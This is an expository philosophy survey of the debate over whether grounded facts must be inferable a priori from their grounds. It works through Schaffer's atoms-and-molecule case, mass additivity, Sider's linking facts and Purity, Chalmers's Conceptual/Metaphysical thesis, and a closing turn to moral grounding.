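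### Do the atoms compose anything?

Things *compose* a further thing when they are parts of it and together make up the whole of it. Universalists hold that any things at all compose something, so your nose and the Eiffel Tower compose an object. Nihilists hold that separate things never compose anything, so there are particles in the shape of a table but no table. Peter van Inwagen, whose work in 1990 started the present debate, thinks that things compose something only when their activities constitute a life, so on his view there are cats but no molecules. Given the three bonded atoms, a nihilist counts three things and a universalist counts seven: the atoms, the three pairs and the trio.

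Neither universalism nor nihilism seems to involve a contradiction. Schaffer points out that both are true of a world with a single atom. Universalism holds there because the atom trivially makes up itself, and nihilism holds because nothing has any smaller parts. Each side must therefore admit that the other's theory is consistent. One can also easily describe three atoms with no fourth thing, or three atoms and all their sums, without contradiction.

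Schaffer says there is an explanatory gap between two levels when the link between them is opaque, meaning that it remains an open question why these grounds go with this result rather than another, or none. Philosophers have explained opacity in terms of conceivability, logical possibility and what one can know a priori. These tests may not be equivalent, so he applies each to the atoms and the molecule.

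On the first test, the link is opaque if we can conceive of the atoms existing without the molecule. Chalmers calls a situation conceivable in a weak sense if careful reflection finds no contradiction in it, and in a strong sense if someone can imagine circumstances that would make it actual. Schaffer thinks three atoms with no molecule are conceivable in both senses, since we need only imagine the atoms in their places and nothing else. The second test is whether the situation is logically possible. Schaffer infers that it is possible from the fact that it is consistent, and treats its conceivability as further evidence. He does not claim that it is *metaphysically* possible, because he reserves that term for worlds where the same facts ground the same things as in ours.

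The third test matters most for the inferability requirement. Schaffer asks how an ideal mind could know by reflection alone that nihilism is false, and he sees no basis for such knowledge. This is more a challenge than an argument, and it has a possible answer. Metaphysicians choose between theories of composition by weighing simplicity, generality and fit with their other beliefs, without running experiments. If these considerations were strong enough, the resulting knowledge would be a priori, even though it would not come from the meaning of the word "part". Schaffer replies that they are never strong enough. He finds a slight overall advantage in universalism, but thinks nobody can know that nihilism is false, whether by reflection or by observation. An ideal reasoner might do better than metaphysicians have so far, but it is hard to say what it would notice that they have missed.

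The nihilist and the universalist disagree about how many things there are, so a defender of the requirement can't treat this as another case like Twain and Clemens, in which the reasoner already has the fact and lacks only a name for it. Restricting the requirement to super-rigid sentences doesn't obviously help either, because the two sides can state their disagreement with words such as "part" and "exists", which are much better candidates than "water" for being super-rigid.

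### What kind of thing would they compose?

Schaffer argues that even if the three atoms compose something, their fusion, this leaves open what that thing is like. As far as the bare theory of parts and wholes is concerned, he says, "that fusion could be a cabbage". To infer that the fusion is a molecule, one also needs principles for how a whole gets its properties from its parts. Some of these properties, such as mass, also belong to the atoms, while others are new, such as miscibility, the capacity of liquids to mix in any proportion.

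To show that these principles are not a priori, Schaffer invents zeroism, the view that wholes exist but have no mass, location or effects. He can't guess why anyone would believe this, and claims only that it is consistent. It fits Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. No force acts on a whole that has no location, and its mass is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. The atoms still move exactly as they otherwise would.

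According to Schaffer, knowing what the word "molecule" means does not help. An individual satisfies the concept if it has the right parts, bonds, mass and charge, but the reasoner still has to find out whether there is a single individual that could satisfy it, since the three atoms are three individuals. The virtual-world machine that Chalmers and Jackson described and Chalmers's later version of it, the "cosmoscope", do not help either. Composition makes no visible difference, so either machine shows the same picture whether or not there is a molecule. Schaffer suspects that the step from parts to wholes seems so easy because we can't see any difference between taking it and not taking it.

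### Adding up the masses

Mass seems the easiest property of a molecule to infer, but nobody can tell from the concept of mass alone that masses add up. The atoms have masses of 1, 1 and 16 in the usual units, which add up to 18 for the molecule. Several philosophers have used this kind of addition as their model of a link that leaves no question open. But McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, points out that the masses of the parts always add up to the mass of the whole in Newtonian mechanics but not in special relativity. For example, a photon has no mass, but by the relativistic formula two photons of energy E that travel in opposite directions have a combined mass of 2E/c².

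The reasoner knows the laws of physics as well as the concept, however, and McQueen argues that in a Newtonian world this is enough. He starts from a textbook derivation by Tom Kibble and Frank Berkshire. Imagine three particles alone in space. By Newton's second law, the total force on each particle equals its mass times its acceleration. By the third law, the forces come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cancel when we add them all together:

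m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ = 0

Now suppose that a rigid bond holds the second and third particles together. They must then have the same acceleration, so a₃ = a₂, and therefore:

m₁a₁ = −(m₂ + m₃)a₂

The bonded pair resists being pushed exactly as a single body of mass m₂ + m₃ would. Mass in this sense is resistance to being pushed, so the pair's mass is m₂ + m₃.

In a real molecule the atoms vibrate, so they have different accelerations, and it is unclear which one counts as the acceleration of the whole. The physicist Norman Feather used the acceleration of the centre of mass. McQueen objects that this is circular, because the standard formula for that point is significant because masses add up. He shows that with a different choice of centre, the mass of the whole would be the square root of the sum of the squares of the parts' masses, which for H2O would be about 16.06. That choice is artificial,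 but the average position of the parts is not, and it could also give a different mass.

McQueen's solution uses David Lewis's idea that a word refers to the most natural of the things that roughly fit it, where the most natural is the one most like the fundamental properties. Across all reasonable candidates for the acceleration of the whole, the sum of the parts' masses gives the best match between the force on the whole and its mass times its acceleration. He concludes that "mass" refers to this sum and that the reasoner can deduce this from the laws. His argument depends on a contestable theory of reference, but we would not have to justify that theory by observing molecules.

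An easier way round the problem is to build additivity into P, as Chalmers and Jackson are willing to do. This seems harmless, since Newton stated such a rule for the motion of wholes, and a complete physics could well include one for mass. But anyone who does this concedes part of Schaffer's point, because the reasoner then relies on a principle about wholes that does not follow from truths about particles.

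Schaffer also objects that the derivations, including McQueen's, assume that a whole moves with its parts, which a zeroist would deny. This objection is weaker than the one about existence. A thing with no location and no effects would hardly count as having these atoms for its parts, so anyone who understands "part" can plausibly rule out zeroism. It is harder to argue that they can also rule out nihilism, and McQueen does not claim this in his derivation. He suggests in a note that one could treat the principle that things compose something as a priori or include it in the physical theory.

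McQueen also uses the example of mass to question an argument about consciousness. Someone who thought additivity was a priori could have argued that all of physics might conceivably be true without any non-additive mass, and that non-additive mass is therefore something over and above physics. Fuller knowledge of physics showed that this would have been a mistake. McQueen suggests that the similar argument about consciousness is inconclusive for the same reason, since nobody yet knows the whole of P. This is a fair warning about relying on what we find conceivable today, but it doesn't settle what an ideal reasoner who knew the whole of P could infer.

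### Principles as links

Schaffer still thinks the atoms ground the molecule. He thinks explanations have three parts: sources, a link and a result. When a rock breaks a window, the impact is the source, the laws of nature are the link and the breakage is the result. In a proof, rules of inference link the premises to the conclusion. In the same way, principles of grounding link the atoms to the molecule. The rock's impact explains the breakage even though nobody could have worked out the laws of nature by pure thought, and Schaffer sees no reason to set a stricter standard for the atoms and the molecule.

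He makes this precise with *structural equation models*, which researchers such as Judea Pearl developed for causation. One first chooses variables for the things that depend on others and the things they depend on, with a range of possible values for each. Let H₁, H₂ and O be the masses of the three atoms and M the mass of the molecule, and let each be any real number. The next step is an equation that says how M depends on the others:

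M = H₁ + H₂ + O

Finally, putting in the actual values, 1, 1 and 16, gives M = 18. If masses multiplied, the same atoms would give M = 16, and if zeroism were true, M would be 0. Someone who knew only that the molecule's mass depends on the three atomic masses could draw an arrow from each atom to the molecule, but couldn't work out M. The equation is extra information, and on Schaffer's view it is not a priori.

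Schaffer extends this to every case in which something concrete grounds something else concrete. Reflection alone can't rule out that only the fundamental things exist, a view that Karen Bennett calls flatworldism. If it were true, there would be particles arranged as they are in a wombat or a society, but no wombats or societies. Schaffer exempts logic and mathematics, accepting that the principle that takes us from "Fred is in New York" to "Fred is in New York or Rome" is a priori. He admits that he can't explain why the a priori should stop where concrete things begin, which is an awkward gap in such a general theory.

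If he is right, the inferability requirement is false as it stands. It would become true if the reasoner could use the principles of grounding as well as the truths about the grounds, much as Chudnoff's opponents could let the reasoner know the enabling conditions. But the amended requirement would be very easy to satisfy, because the right principle lets the reasoner infer the grounded fact in every case, including experience. Even if nobody can infer experience from physics alone, it would no longer follow that physics does not ground experience.

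### Three ways to keep the requirement

Chalmers anticipated this kind of case in *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding*, where he describes three views on which a sum of parts is no exception to the rule that grounding comes with a conceptual link. On the first, there is no fact about whether the sum exists. On the second, there is such a fact, but it is conceptually trivial. On the third, the parts don't fully ground the sum. He prefers the first two, but allows that someone who rejects all three may have to accept some grounding without a conceptual link.

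If there is no fact about whether the atoms compose anything, then there is nothing for them to ground, and the case is no counterexample to the inferability requirement. Schaffer objects that this conflicts with chemistry, according to which there plainly are H2O molecules. He adds that such a theory ought to treat all existence claims alike, so there would be no fact about whether experiences exist either, and dualists could not even state their view. The second objection is too quick, because there is a principled reason to treat experiences differently. One can think the dispute about composition is empty because nothing anyone could observe or care about depends on it, whereas it does matter to someone whether they are in pain.

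Chalmers thinks there is no fact about sums when philosophers debate what ultimately exists, but that when chemists say there is a molecule in the flask, their claim is true and follows trivially from the facts about the atoms. Schaffer answers that the concept of a molecule determines only what an individual must be like to count as one, not that there is such an individual. If we stretch the notion of conceptual truth to cover the inference from the atoms to the molecule, he sees no reason not to stretch it further, to cover the inference from facts about neurons to the fact that someone is miserable.

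Aleksiev, in *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*, thinks that this last step begs the question. He traces the dispute to two conceptions of a molecule. On Schaffer's conception, a molecule is something over and above its atoms, so we shouldn't expect its existence to follow from theirs. On the conception that Chalmers and Philip Goff share, it is nothing over and above them. Goff's example is a party. When people are dancing and drinking together, there is already a party, and it isn't a further thing. Dualists who think of molecules this way can hold that the facts about atoms entail a priori that there are molecules, and still deny that experience is nothing over and above the brain, so Schaffer can't assume against them that it is.

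Aleksiev successfully answers the charge that conceptual links must all be accepted or all rejected. But his defence doesn't show that molecules are like parties, and he admits that neither side argues for its conception. Schaffer can also question what "nothing over and above" means. If it means that the molecule just is the atoms, then neither grounds the other and the requirement does not apply. If it means something weaker, the defender has to explain how the molecule can be a fourth thing and yet add nothing to the three atoms.

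The remaining option is that the atoms only partly ground the molecule, perhaps because the principle of composition is also part of the ground. The full ground would then entail the molecule a priori. Schaffer would reply that this confuses links with sources. He compares it to Lewis Carroll's story in which Achilles keeps adding rules of inference to his premises and never reaches a conclusion, because each addition needs another rule. The comparison is not decisive, because adding *one* principle to the grounds starts no regress. Once "masses add up" is a premise, the molecule's mass follows by arithmetic. The stronger reply is that this option removes the contrast that opponents of physicalism draw between experience and chemistry. If the need for a principle shows that atoms do not fully ground a molecule, then physics does not fully ground chemistry either. This leaves open what grounds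 the principles themselves.

### Peanuts and koalas

Schaffer mainly wanted to show that the gap between physics and experience is not special. According to Aleksiev, arguments that this gap refutes physicalism tacitly assume that true grounding never leaves gaps, and the evidence for this assumption is that physics seems to entail the truths about large objects. If there are gaps everywhere, the assumption has no support.

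Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, first objects to the method, arguing that if the link between a ground and what it grounds need not be intelligible, almost anything could ground anything. He imagines "peanutists", who believe that the only fundamental thing is a peanut at the back of his pantry. They posit a principle that maps each state of the peanut to a state of some koala, and so on for everything else. Given the principle, facts about the peanut entail facts about the koalas. Rabin wants a way of doing metaphysics that lets us laugh at this theory rather than take it seriously.

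Schaffer's suggested answer is that we should choose principles of grounding as we choose laws of nature, by looking for the simplest and strongest overall system. A principle that had to list the state of every koala separately would be about as complicated as the facts about the koalas, so it would do badly on simplicity. Pure reflection also can't rule out that a peanut *causes* the tides, and nobody thinks that this discredits physics. Rabin grants that his objection is not fatal and asks only for some procedure to screen out the crazy theories. Preferring simpler overall systems is a reasonable start on such a procedure.

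Rabin's other worry about principles is harder to answer. He imagines a law that any system in a certain computational state has an experience of red. Dualists such as Chalmers can accept such laws as fundamental laws of nature. But if we call the same law a principle of grounding, Schaffer's theory classes the result as physicalism, because only the grounds need to be physical. Schaffer can say that a principle of grounding, unlike a law of nature, makes it metaphysically impossible for the computation to occur without the experience. But he also defines the metaphysically possible worlds as those that share our principles of grounding, so this answer presupposes the distinction that Rabin wants him to explain. Without an independent way to tell principles of grounding from laws of nature, it is unclear whether someone who accepts the law thinks that computation *grounds* experience or merely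 that the two always occur together.

Rabin also argues that experience has a gap of its own. Even if nobody can rule out nihilism, and so nobody can infer that there are koalas, an ideal reasoner who knew where all the particles were could infer that some of them are "arranged koala-wise", which is how a nihilist describes what the rest of us call a koala. The reasoner could not infer that any particles are arranged consciousness-wise. For those who doubt that grounding is a matter of parts, he restates the point by saying that the physical facts entail a priori that the world is "laid out as if" there were koalas, but not that it is laid out as if there were experiences.

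This suggests a weaker version of the inferability requirement. Perhaps grounds need only entail that everything is arranged as if the grounded thing existed, not that it does exist. Molecules and koalas satisfy this version, but experience apparently does not.

Schaffer could answer that "as if" already contains the principles he is asking for. Rabin explains that the world is laid out as if there were koalas when there would be koalas, given the kind of grounding that permits them. By that standard, the world is also laid out as if there were experiences, given the kind of grounding that permits experiences. The two cases still seem to differ, because a koala is an animal with a certain shape, organs and habits, so a reasoner with the concept of a koala can tell which arrangements of particles to look for. It is not obvious that a reasoner could do this with the concept of pain. This difference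 is real, but it is a difference between our concepts, and it takes a further argument to show that grounding must reflect it.

### Bonds without molecules

In *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, Sassarini agrees with Rabin and tries to state the difference between the two gaps more exactly. She borrows Chalmers's distinction between ordinary claims about what exists and the claims metaphysicians make when they debate what exists strictly speaking. A nihilist can agree with a chemist that there is, in the ordinary sense, a molecule in the flask, and deny it only in the metaphysical debate.

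She then compares three possible worlds. In one, atoms never bond. In another, they bond but compose nothing. In the third, they bond and compose molecules. Chemistry explains why our world is not the first by describing how atoms attract each other and share electrons. Only a metaphysical principle could settle whether it is the second or the third, and this is the gap Schaffer has found. The corresponding worlds for pain are one where nothing hurts, one where brain states hurt although there is strictly no such property as painfulness, and one where there is such a property. The traditional puzzle is why our world isn't the first of these. Sassarini thinks Schaffer's principles address only the choice between the other two, which would seem the same to anyone living in them.

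She also argues that Schaffer's comparison between zombies and lifeless matter fails. His "dead world" has all our particles but no organisms, because nothing composes anything. The particles there are still arranged like organisms and behave like them. But a zombie world, which is physically like ours but without any experience, lacks even the appearance of pain.

Schaffer's best answer is to deny that the three worlds correspond in this way. Atoms can be bonded as though they formed a molecule without forming one, but if a brain state hurts, then there is pain, and it is hard to see what else would have to exist for the pain to be genuine. Sassarini mentions that some philosophers make this point against those who think experience is an illusion. If the philosophers who make this point are right, her second and third worlds are the same, and the only question left is whether there is any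 pain. A principle that takes physical states to pains answers that question, because it rules out a world with our physics where nothing hurts.

One can still ask why that principle holds. Sassarini follows Joseph Levine in thinking that once we know the chemistry of water, nothing is left to ask about why it is liquid at room temperature, whereas a link between brain states and feelings seems arbitrary however much we know. Schaffer would say that we can equally ask why masses add up, and that familiarity keeps us from asking. McQueen's derivation counts against him, since it answers that question for a Newtonian world. Nobody has a similar derivation for pain, but nobody has one for the claim that atoms compose anything either.

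Aleksiev makes a different argument for those who accept Schaffer's conception of a molecule as something over and above its atoms. He calls a gap *deeply opaque* if we can learn nothing about the nature of the ground by reflecting on the grounded thing with concepts that fully reveal its nature. The nature of an H2O molecule includes two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom and the bonds between them, so its gap is not deeply opaque. Pain is by nature something that hurts, and reflecting on its hurting won't reveal the structure of a brain. The atoms seem to provide much of the explanation of the molecule, whereas the principle seems to provide nearly all of the explanation of pain. Aleksiev thinks this needs an explanation.

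Aleksiev acknowledges that Schaffer can accept the demand without giving up his view. One explanation would be that our concept of pain does not reveal pain's full nature. If Schaffer said this, he would revive an old debate about such concepts, which he had hoped to avoid, and concede that experience is special in some way. He could also reply that pain may not be the only such case, since Aleksiev allows that the gap between physical facts and moral value might also be deeply opaque.

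Aleksiev starts from the grounded thing and asks what it reveals about its ground, but the inferability requirement says that a reasoner must be able to go the other way, from the ground to the grounded thing. Someone who knows what a molecule is can say which atoms it would need without knowing whether those atoms compose one.

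## A city and what links it to the particles

On Schaffer's account, a principle links the atoms to the molecule, and nothing grounds the principle. In *Ground grounded*, Sider (2020) objects to such ungrounded principles and illustrates the problem with a city. New York is a city, presumably because of some vast fact about the quantum state of the universe. If so, there is also a third fact, the *linking fact*, that the physical fact grounds the city fact. The case fits the inferability requirement if an ideal reasoner could work out the linking fact from the concepts involved. But if the linking fact rests on something that can't be learned from any concept, the particles may make New York a city even though no reasoner could tell this from the particles.

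### The problem

Sider asks whether the linking fact has a ground of its own. The problem takes five steps:

1. Some physical fact fully grounds the fact that New York is a city.
2. The linking fact is partly about being a city.
3. No ungrounded fact is about anything non-fundamental, such as being a city.
4. So the linking fact has a ground.
5. But it is hard to see what its ground could be.

Sider calls the third step *Purity*. He supports it by imagining God creating the world by decree. God would have to decree every ungrounded fact, and everything else would follow, but surely none of the decrees would have to mention cities. Purity allows some linking facts to be ungrounded. For example, the fact that something has charge grounds the fact that something has charge or mass. If charge, mass, "or" and grounding are all fundamental, this linking fact can be ungrounded. The problem arises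 for facts that link a lower level to a higher one.

Elgin argues in *Unstructured Purity* that Purity has two readings, because one can build the same fact from different constituents. For example, we can build the fact that Narcissus loves himself from Narcissus and either the property of loving oneself or the property of loving Narcissus. On the strong reading, an ungrounded fact has only fundamental constituents however we build it. On the weak reading, at least one way of building it must use only fundamental constituents. Elgin thinks the usual arguments support only the weak reading. The linking fact could then be ungrounded, provided that we could also build it without the property of being a city. The obvious way to do so is to identify being a city with some very complicated physical property, but many philosophers turned to grounding because they doubted that there were such identities.

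Accepting step 4 starts a regress. Whatever grounds the linking fact, the fact that it does so is also partly about being a city, so it needs a ground too, and so on without end. Sider argues that this regress is harmless, though Karen Bennett once thought it a serious difficulty. In a harmful regress, the city fact would depend on a second fact, the second on a third, and so on, with no first fact to ground the rest. Here the physical fact grounds the city fact at the first step, and each later step gives the ground of a different fact. Nobody worries that we can also ask what grounds the fact that there is at least one number, then at least two, and so on.

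That leaves step 5, and philosophers have proposed several grounds for the linking fact.

### What the concept settles

The inferability requirement is most plausible if the linking fact follows from conceptual truths. In *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding*, Chalmers considers the idea that the most basic principles of grounding are conceptual truths. For example, it may be a conceptual truth that whenever p is true, it grounds "p or q". Less basic linking facts would follow from principles like this one together with the fundamental facts. An ideal reasoner could then work out from the physics both that New York is a city and that the physics makes it one.

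Sider objects that the connection can't be a matter of meaning, because "language per se knows nothing of quantum mechanics". This is true, but the proposal doesn't need to define "city" in quantum-mechanical terms. Someone who knew where eight million people slept, worked, traded and paid their taxes could tell that they lived in a city. It is harder to infer the facts about those people from the quantum state, and this is the change of scale that Elpidorou and Schaffer question. Sider also denies that the connection is a priori, but he refers to Schaffer to defend this claim, so the city example adds no new argument for it.

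A conceptual truth about cities is still a truth about cities, so Purity seems to require a ground for it. Chalmers suggests that conceptual truths need no explanation, or perhaps that they are grounded in the empty set. In the second case, their ground contains no facts, much as a theorem of logic can be proved without premises. This exemption is less suspicious than it may look, because if it is a conceptual truth that a settlement of a certain kind is a city, then God has nothing further to decree once the settlement is there.

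### What it is to be a city

Another proposal appeals to the *essence* of being a city, meaning what it is to be one, regardless of what speakers know about it. Rosen conjectures that every linking fact is an instance of a general principle, and that an essence explains each such principle. For example, a ball may be blue because it is cerulean. Cerulean is a shade of blue, and part of the essence of blue is that anything with a shade of blue is blue because it has that shade. Rosen says that anyone who knows this should find it unsurprising that being cerulean makes the ball blue.

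This pattern would need several stages to apply to New York. The nature of a city may include the principle that any large, lasting settlement with its own government is a city because it is such a settlement. The natures of settlements and governments would then have to link them to people, and so on down to the particles.

Essences support the inferability requirement only where having the concept of a thing is enough to know its essence. This is plausible for blue and perhaps for cities, which people invented and whose nature is hardly hidden. It is less plausible for acids, since people used the word "acid" for centuries before anyone knew of protons. The Blog of the APA's *Comment on Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) raises the same doubt about pain, namely whether an appeal to the nature of the grounded thing makes the linking fact intelligible.

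Rosen doubts that essences explain every general principle of grounding. He tentatively allows for exceptions, called *Moorean connections* after the philosopher G. E. Moore. One example would be the principle that certain nerve firings always ground pain. Necessary truths would then have two sources, essences and basic laws of grounding, which Rosen finds untidy but not clearly objectionable. If there are Moorean connections, the requirement probably fails for them, since even knowing the essence of everything involved would not reveal the link.

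### Facts that are not apt to have grounds

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta also appeals to essence, holding that the physical fact and a fact about the essence of being a city together ground the linking fact. The essential fact might be that, by the nature of being a city, New York is a city if its particles are arranged in a certain way. But this is also a fact about being a city, so it violates Purity if it has no ground, and finding a ground for it is no easier than finding one for the linking fact.

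Dasgupta replies that facts about essence are *autonomous*, meaning that they are not apt to have grounds. It makes sense to ask what grounds an ordinary fundamental fact, and the answer is "nothing", but the question does not make sense for an autonomous fact. He therefore restricts Purity to facts that are apt to have grounds.

Two comparisons explain the idea. Mathematicians can't prove the axiom of choice from the other standard axioms of set theory, but it made sense to try, whereas a definition is not the kind of thing one proves. Similarly, one can sensibly ask what caused the initial state of the universe, even if nothing did, but Dasgupta thinks the question of what caused 2 + 3 to equal 5 doesn't arise.

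Sider replies that these questions do have answers. A definition isn't a theorem because theorems are, by stipulation, sentences of a particular formal language, and the definition is a statement about that language. Mathematical truths have no causes because only events in time have causes. In each case we know at once that the answer is "no", because the relation applies only to certain things. But grounding has no such limit, because the aim of metaphysical explanation is to account for everything. So if being a city has a certain essence, we can ask what that fact consists in.

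Sider is right that neither comparison shows a similar limit on grounding. Dasgupta's idea still has some appeal, since it would be odd to ask why bachelors are unmarried, as if they might have turned out otherwise. But that question is odd because being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. When the concept doesn't reveal the essence, as with acids, it sounds less confused to ask why the essence is what it is. So autonomy is most convincing where an ideal reasoner could infer the grounded fact anyway, and it gives the requirement no support elsewhere.

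### Laws, and the physical fact by itself

A third proposal is that a general law of metaphysics accounts for the linking fact, as Schaffer's principles do for molecules. Explanations by grounding do seem to be general. deRosset (2018), in *The Nonreductivist's Trouble with Explanation*, gives the example of an oxygen nucleus with a mass of 15.994915 atomic mass units. The fact that it contains exactly eight protons can't fully explain this mass, since other nuclei with eight protons contain fewer neutrons and have a different mass. deRosset calls these *confounding cases*, in which the proposed ground is present but the grounded fact is missing. Adding to the ground that the nucleus also contains exactly eight neutrons removes the confounding cases.

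By the same reasoning, if the physical fact makes New York a city, any other place with the relevant physical features must be one too. This doesn't tell us whether a reasoner could infer from the physical fact that New York is a city. The other oxygen nuclei are real, and they refute the explanation whether or not anyone could have predicted them. But a reasoner who can't rule out a confounding case by reflection hasn't found one. So the proposal is compatible with the inferability requirement, but it supports the requirement only if the laws are a priori, and Schaffer thinks they are not. Purity is also a problem for the laws if they mention cities. Sider complains that Schaffer, like Dasgupta, has invented a status for facts that obey some of the rules for ungrounded facts and some for grounded ones.

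Perhaps the physical fact alone explains why it makes New York a city. Sider reports that Bennett and deRosset hold that whenever one fact grounds another, it also grounds the fact that it does so. This view satisfies Purity, but Sider doubts that a fact purely about quantum mechanics could account for a relation between itself and a city. The ground of the fact that Harry met Sally, for example, has to involve both of them and some connection between them. Dasgupta adds that the view gives different linking facts the same ground. "Fred is in New York" grounds both "Fred is in New York or Rome" and "it is not the case that Fred is not in New York". But one would expect the explanation of the link to involve the nature of "or" in the first case and of "not" in the second.

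The inferability requirement has unusually strong consequences on Bennett and deRosset's view. If the physical fact fully grounds the linking fact, the requirement implies that the reasoner can infer the linking fact too. Their view doesn't show that the reasoner can do this, because it addresses what explains the linking fact, not who could follow the explanation.

### Sider's own answer

Sider thinks we should stop looking for a simple formula. Nobody can say exactly which physical fact makes New York a city, but we can still believe that one does. He thinks linking facts may likewise have complicated grounds that we know little about. These grounds might include patterns in what happens and facts about necessity, language and what is fundamental.

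To show that such grounds can respect Purity, he considers the fact that something's being a table grounds its being a table or a chair. Part of what grounds this fact may be the generalisation that all tables are tables or chairs. The instances of the generalisation, together with the fact that there are no further things, ground it. An instance holds because of the physical make-up of a particular table or chair. The fundamental facts are therefore all physical, and none of them involves the notion of a table or a chair.

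On this view, the reasoner might be able to infer the city from the physical fact but not the linking fact, whose grounds would include patterns elsewhere in the world. That would be no objection to the inferability requirement. But another of Sider's examples would be. Suppose we could list every specific physical way of being a table, and consider the statement:

Necessarily, something is a table if and only if it has a property on the list.

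To find what grounds this, Sider suggests replacing the word "table" with the list. This gives the statement that, necessarily, something has a property on the list if and only if it has a property on the list. That is a truth of logic, so anyone can know it a priori. Sider says the original statement could be false for all we know a priori. If the truth of logic fully grounds the original statement, the requirement fails, because a reasoner who could infer the statement a priori from something known a priori would also know the statement a priori.

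Sider accepts this result and says that what grounds a fact is not an a priori matter. A defender of the requirement can question whether the statement about tables is beyond the ideal reasoner. We can't go through an endless list of physical arrangements and judge whether each is a table, but a reasoner without human limits might be able to. Sider also thinks that the real nature of a table probably concerns its function, not a list of physical arrangements, and functions are easier to recognise from the concept. The defender can also reply that the two statements may express the same fact, in which case neither grounds the other. Sider assumes that they express different facts, but mentions that some philosophers would disagree.

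The linking fact may also have no explanation. Purity rules this out for New York, and anyone who still accepts an unexplained link there has little reason to expect that a reasoner could find it. But a link without a ground can still be inferable. Perhaps nothing grounds the link between "something has charge" and "something has charge or mass", yet any beginner in logic can infer the second from the first.

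### The Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis

Chalmers states the requirement in its strongest general form in his *Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis*. It says that one super-rigid truth conceptually grounds another if and only if it metaphysically grounds it, meaning that the first makes the second true. Whatever is conceptually grounded follows from its grounds by virtue of the concepts, so the thesis implies that super-rigid truths can be inferred from the super-rigid truths that metaphysically ground them.

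Without the restriction, "charge" would be a counterexample to the thesis in both directions. Suppose "charge" means, roughly, the property that plays a certain role in the laws of physics. Then the truth that a particle has a property with this role may conceptually ground the truth that it has charge. But the particle's having charge may be fundamental, in which case nothing grounds it metaphysically. In the other direction, truths about charge and spin help to metaphysically ground truths about a table, although nobody's concept of a table involves charge or spin. "Electron" raises a similar problem. Smithson, in *Heuristics for Conceptual Grounding*, points out that being an electron and having a property with the electron role are plausibly the same fact under two descriptions. If so, neither grounds the other metaphysically.

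Super-rigid physical truths describe the roles themselves, without these words, in terms of logic, mathematics, laws and perhaps space and time. Chalmers thinks that these truths can ground truths about things like squares and computers both conceptually and metaphysically, because fine-grained structure determines coarse-grained structure. The name "New York" isn't super-rigid, so in Sider's example the thesis applies at most to the truth that there is a city. Even that is a harder case than the square, because a city depends on what its inhabitants think and intend.

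Chalmers looks for exceptions and finds only disputed ones. A posteriori physicalists think physical facts ground experience without a conceptual link. Some metaphysicians think the same about parts and wholes, as do some moral realists about right and wrong. He concludes only that there are no *clear* exceptions.

Smithson thinks there is a clear exception, but in the direction that the requirement doesn't need. "Fred is male and unmarried" conceptually grounds "Fred is a bachelor". Smithson imagines a community much like ours that has no word "bachelor" and always says "unmarried male". These speakers would miss nothing about the world's structure, so he concludes that the link is only a matter of language. Rosen would reply that the two facts are distinct, because the simpler one, that Fred is a bachelor, does not contain the parts that its analysis identifies.

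Smithson goes further and argues that a fact conceptually grounded in others can't also be metaphysically grounded in them. Applied to cities, his question is whether people who knew everything about the streets, the inhabitants and their government, but had no word for a city, would be missing anything. If they wouldn't, his argument suggests that these facts don't metaphysically ground the city, so the step from them to the city wouldn't test whether grounded facts must be inferable from their grounds.

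### Would the link be brute?

Chalmers only sketches an argument for the thesis. Suppose that one super-rigid truth grounds another, but there is no conceptual link from the first to the second. With a word like "water", the link may be missing only because the reasoner doesn't know which liquid the word stands for. Super-rigid expressions rule out this explanation, so it would be a brute fact that the first truth grounds the second. But there are no such brute facts, so there must be a conceptual link whenever one super-rigid truth grounds another.

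The argument is modelled on one about necessity, according to which a necessary truth in super-rigid terms would be brute if nobody could know it a priori. As a stronger consideration, Chalmers suggests that our idea of necessity comes from our idea of what we could know or rule out by reasoning, and that we don't understand any kind of necessity independent of this. Similarly, we may not understand any kind of grounding independent of conceptual grounding. He acknowledges that he has not argued for the Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis at length. He has defended the link between necessity and the a priori elsewhere, and is more confident of that link than of this thesis.

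A critic can most easily resist the step from "no conceptual link" to "brute". Essences, laws and Sider's mixture of patterns and necessities would all explain the linking fact, and none of them has to be a priori. Chalmers could ask what explains the essence or the law, since if nothing does, it is itself brute. This reply works against Schaffer and against Rosen's Moorean connections. It works less well against Sider, who holds that the linking fact has grounds all the way down to physics, though he doesn't say exactly what they are.

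The premise that no grounding is brute is also open to question. Chalmers is willing to accept fundamental laws of nature that connect brains with experiences, so he needs a reason to deny that laws of grounding could be equally basic. Purity gives him one, because an ungrounded link between neurons and pain would be a fundamental fact about pain, and physicalists hold that there are no such facts. Those who reject Purity, or accept only Elgin's weak reading of it, can still hold that the link is brute.

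Readers seem to understand Rosen's example, in which nerve firings ground pain without any conceptual link between the two. This suggests that we do have some grip on grounding without conceptual links. Chalmers could answer that people also seem to understand the claim that there is a largest prime number, even though it can't be true.

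## A wrong act and the natural facts

Suppose Tom promises to drive his neighbour Ruth to hospital for an operation, but on the morning he can't be bothered and stays in bed, so Ruth misses her appointment. Tom acted wrongly, and it seems clear why. He gave his word, Ruth relied on it, and he stayed in bed anyway. Philosophers call facts like these *natural*, meaning roughly that we can state them without moral words such as "wrong" or "ought". If they fully ground the wrongness, the inferability requirement implies that an ideal reasoner could work out from them a priori that Tom acted wrongly. Many philosophers doubt that the reasoner could do this by reflecting on concepts alone, and in *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* Chalmers calls moral truths an especially tricky case for his Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis.

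### What makes the act wrong

If an act is wrong, something about it must make it wrong. Rosen uses this as one of his first examples of grounding, and adds that the reasons may come in layers. Breaking a promise may be wrong because it is a breach of trust, and a breach of trust may be wrong because it violates rules of cooperation that nobody could reasonably reject. He also separates what makes acts wrong from what wrongness is. For example, we can be sure that Tom's laziness counts against him without defining "wrong".

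Anyone who does just what Tom did, in a possible world where all the other natural facts are the same too, also acts wrongly. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012) point out in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics* that even *non-naturalists*, who think that moral properties are something over and above natural ones, accept this. So the moral facts supervene on the natural facts. But, as with the dispute about what makes the law what it is, people can agree on the supervenience and still disagree about whether the natural facts alone ground the moral facts.

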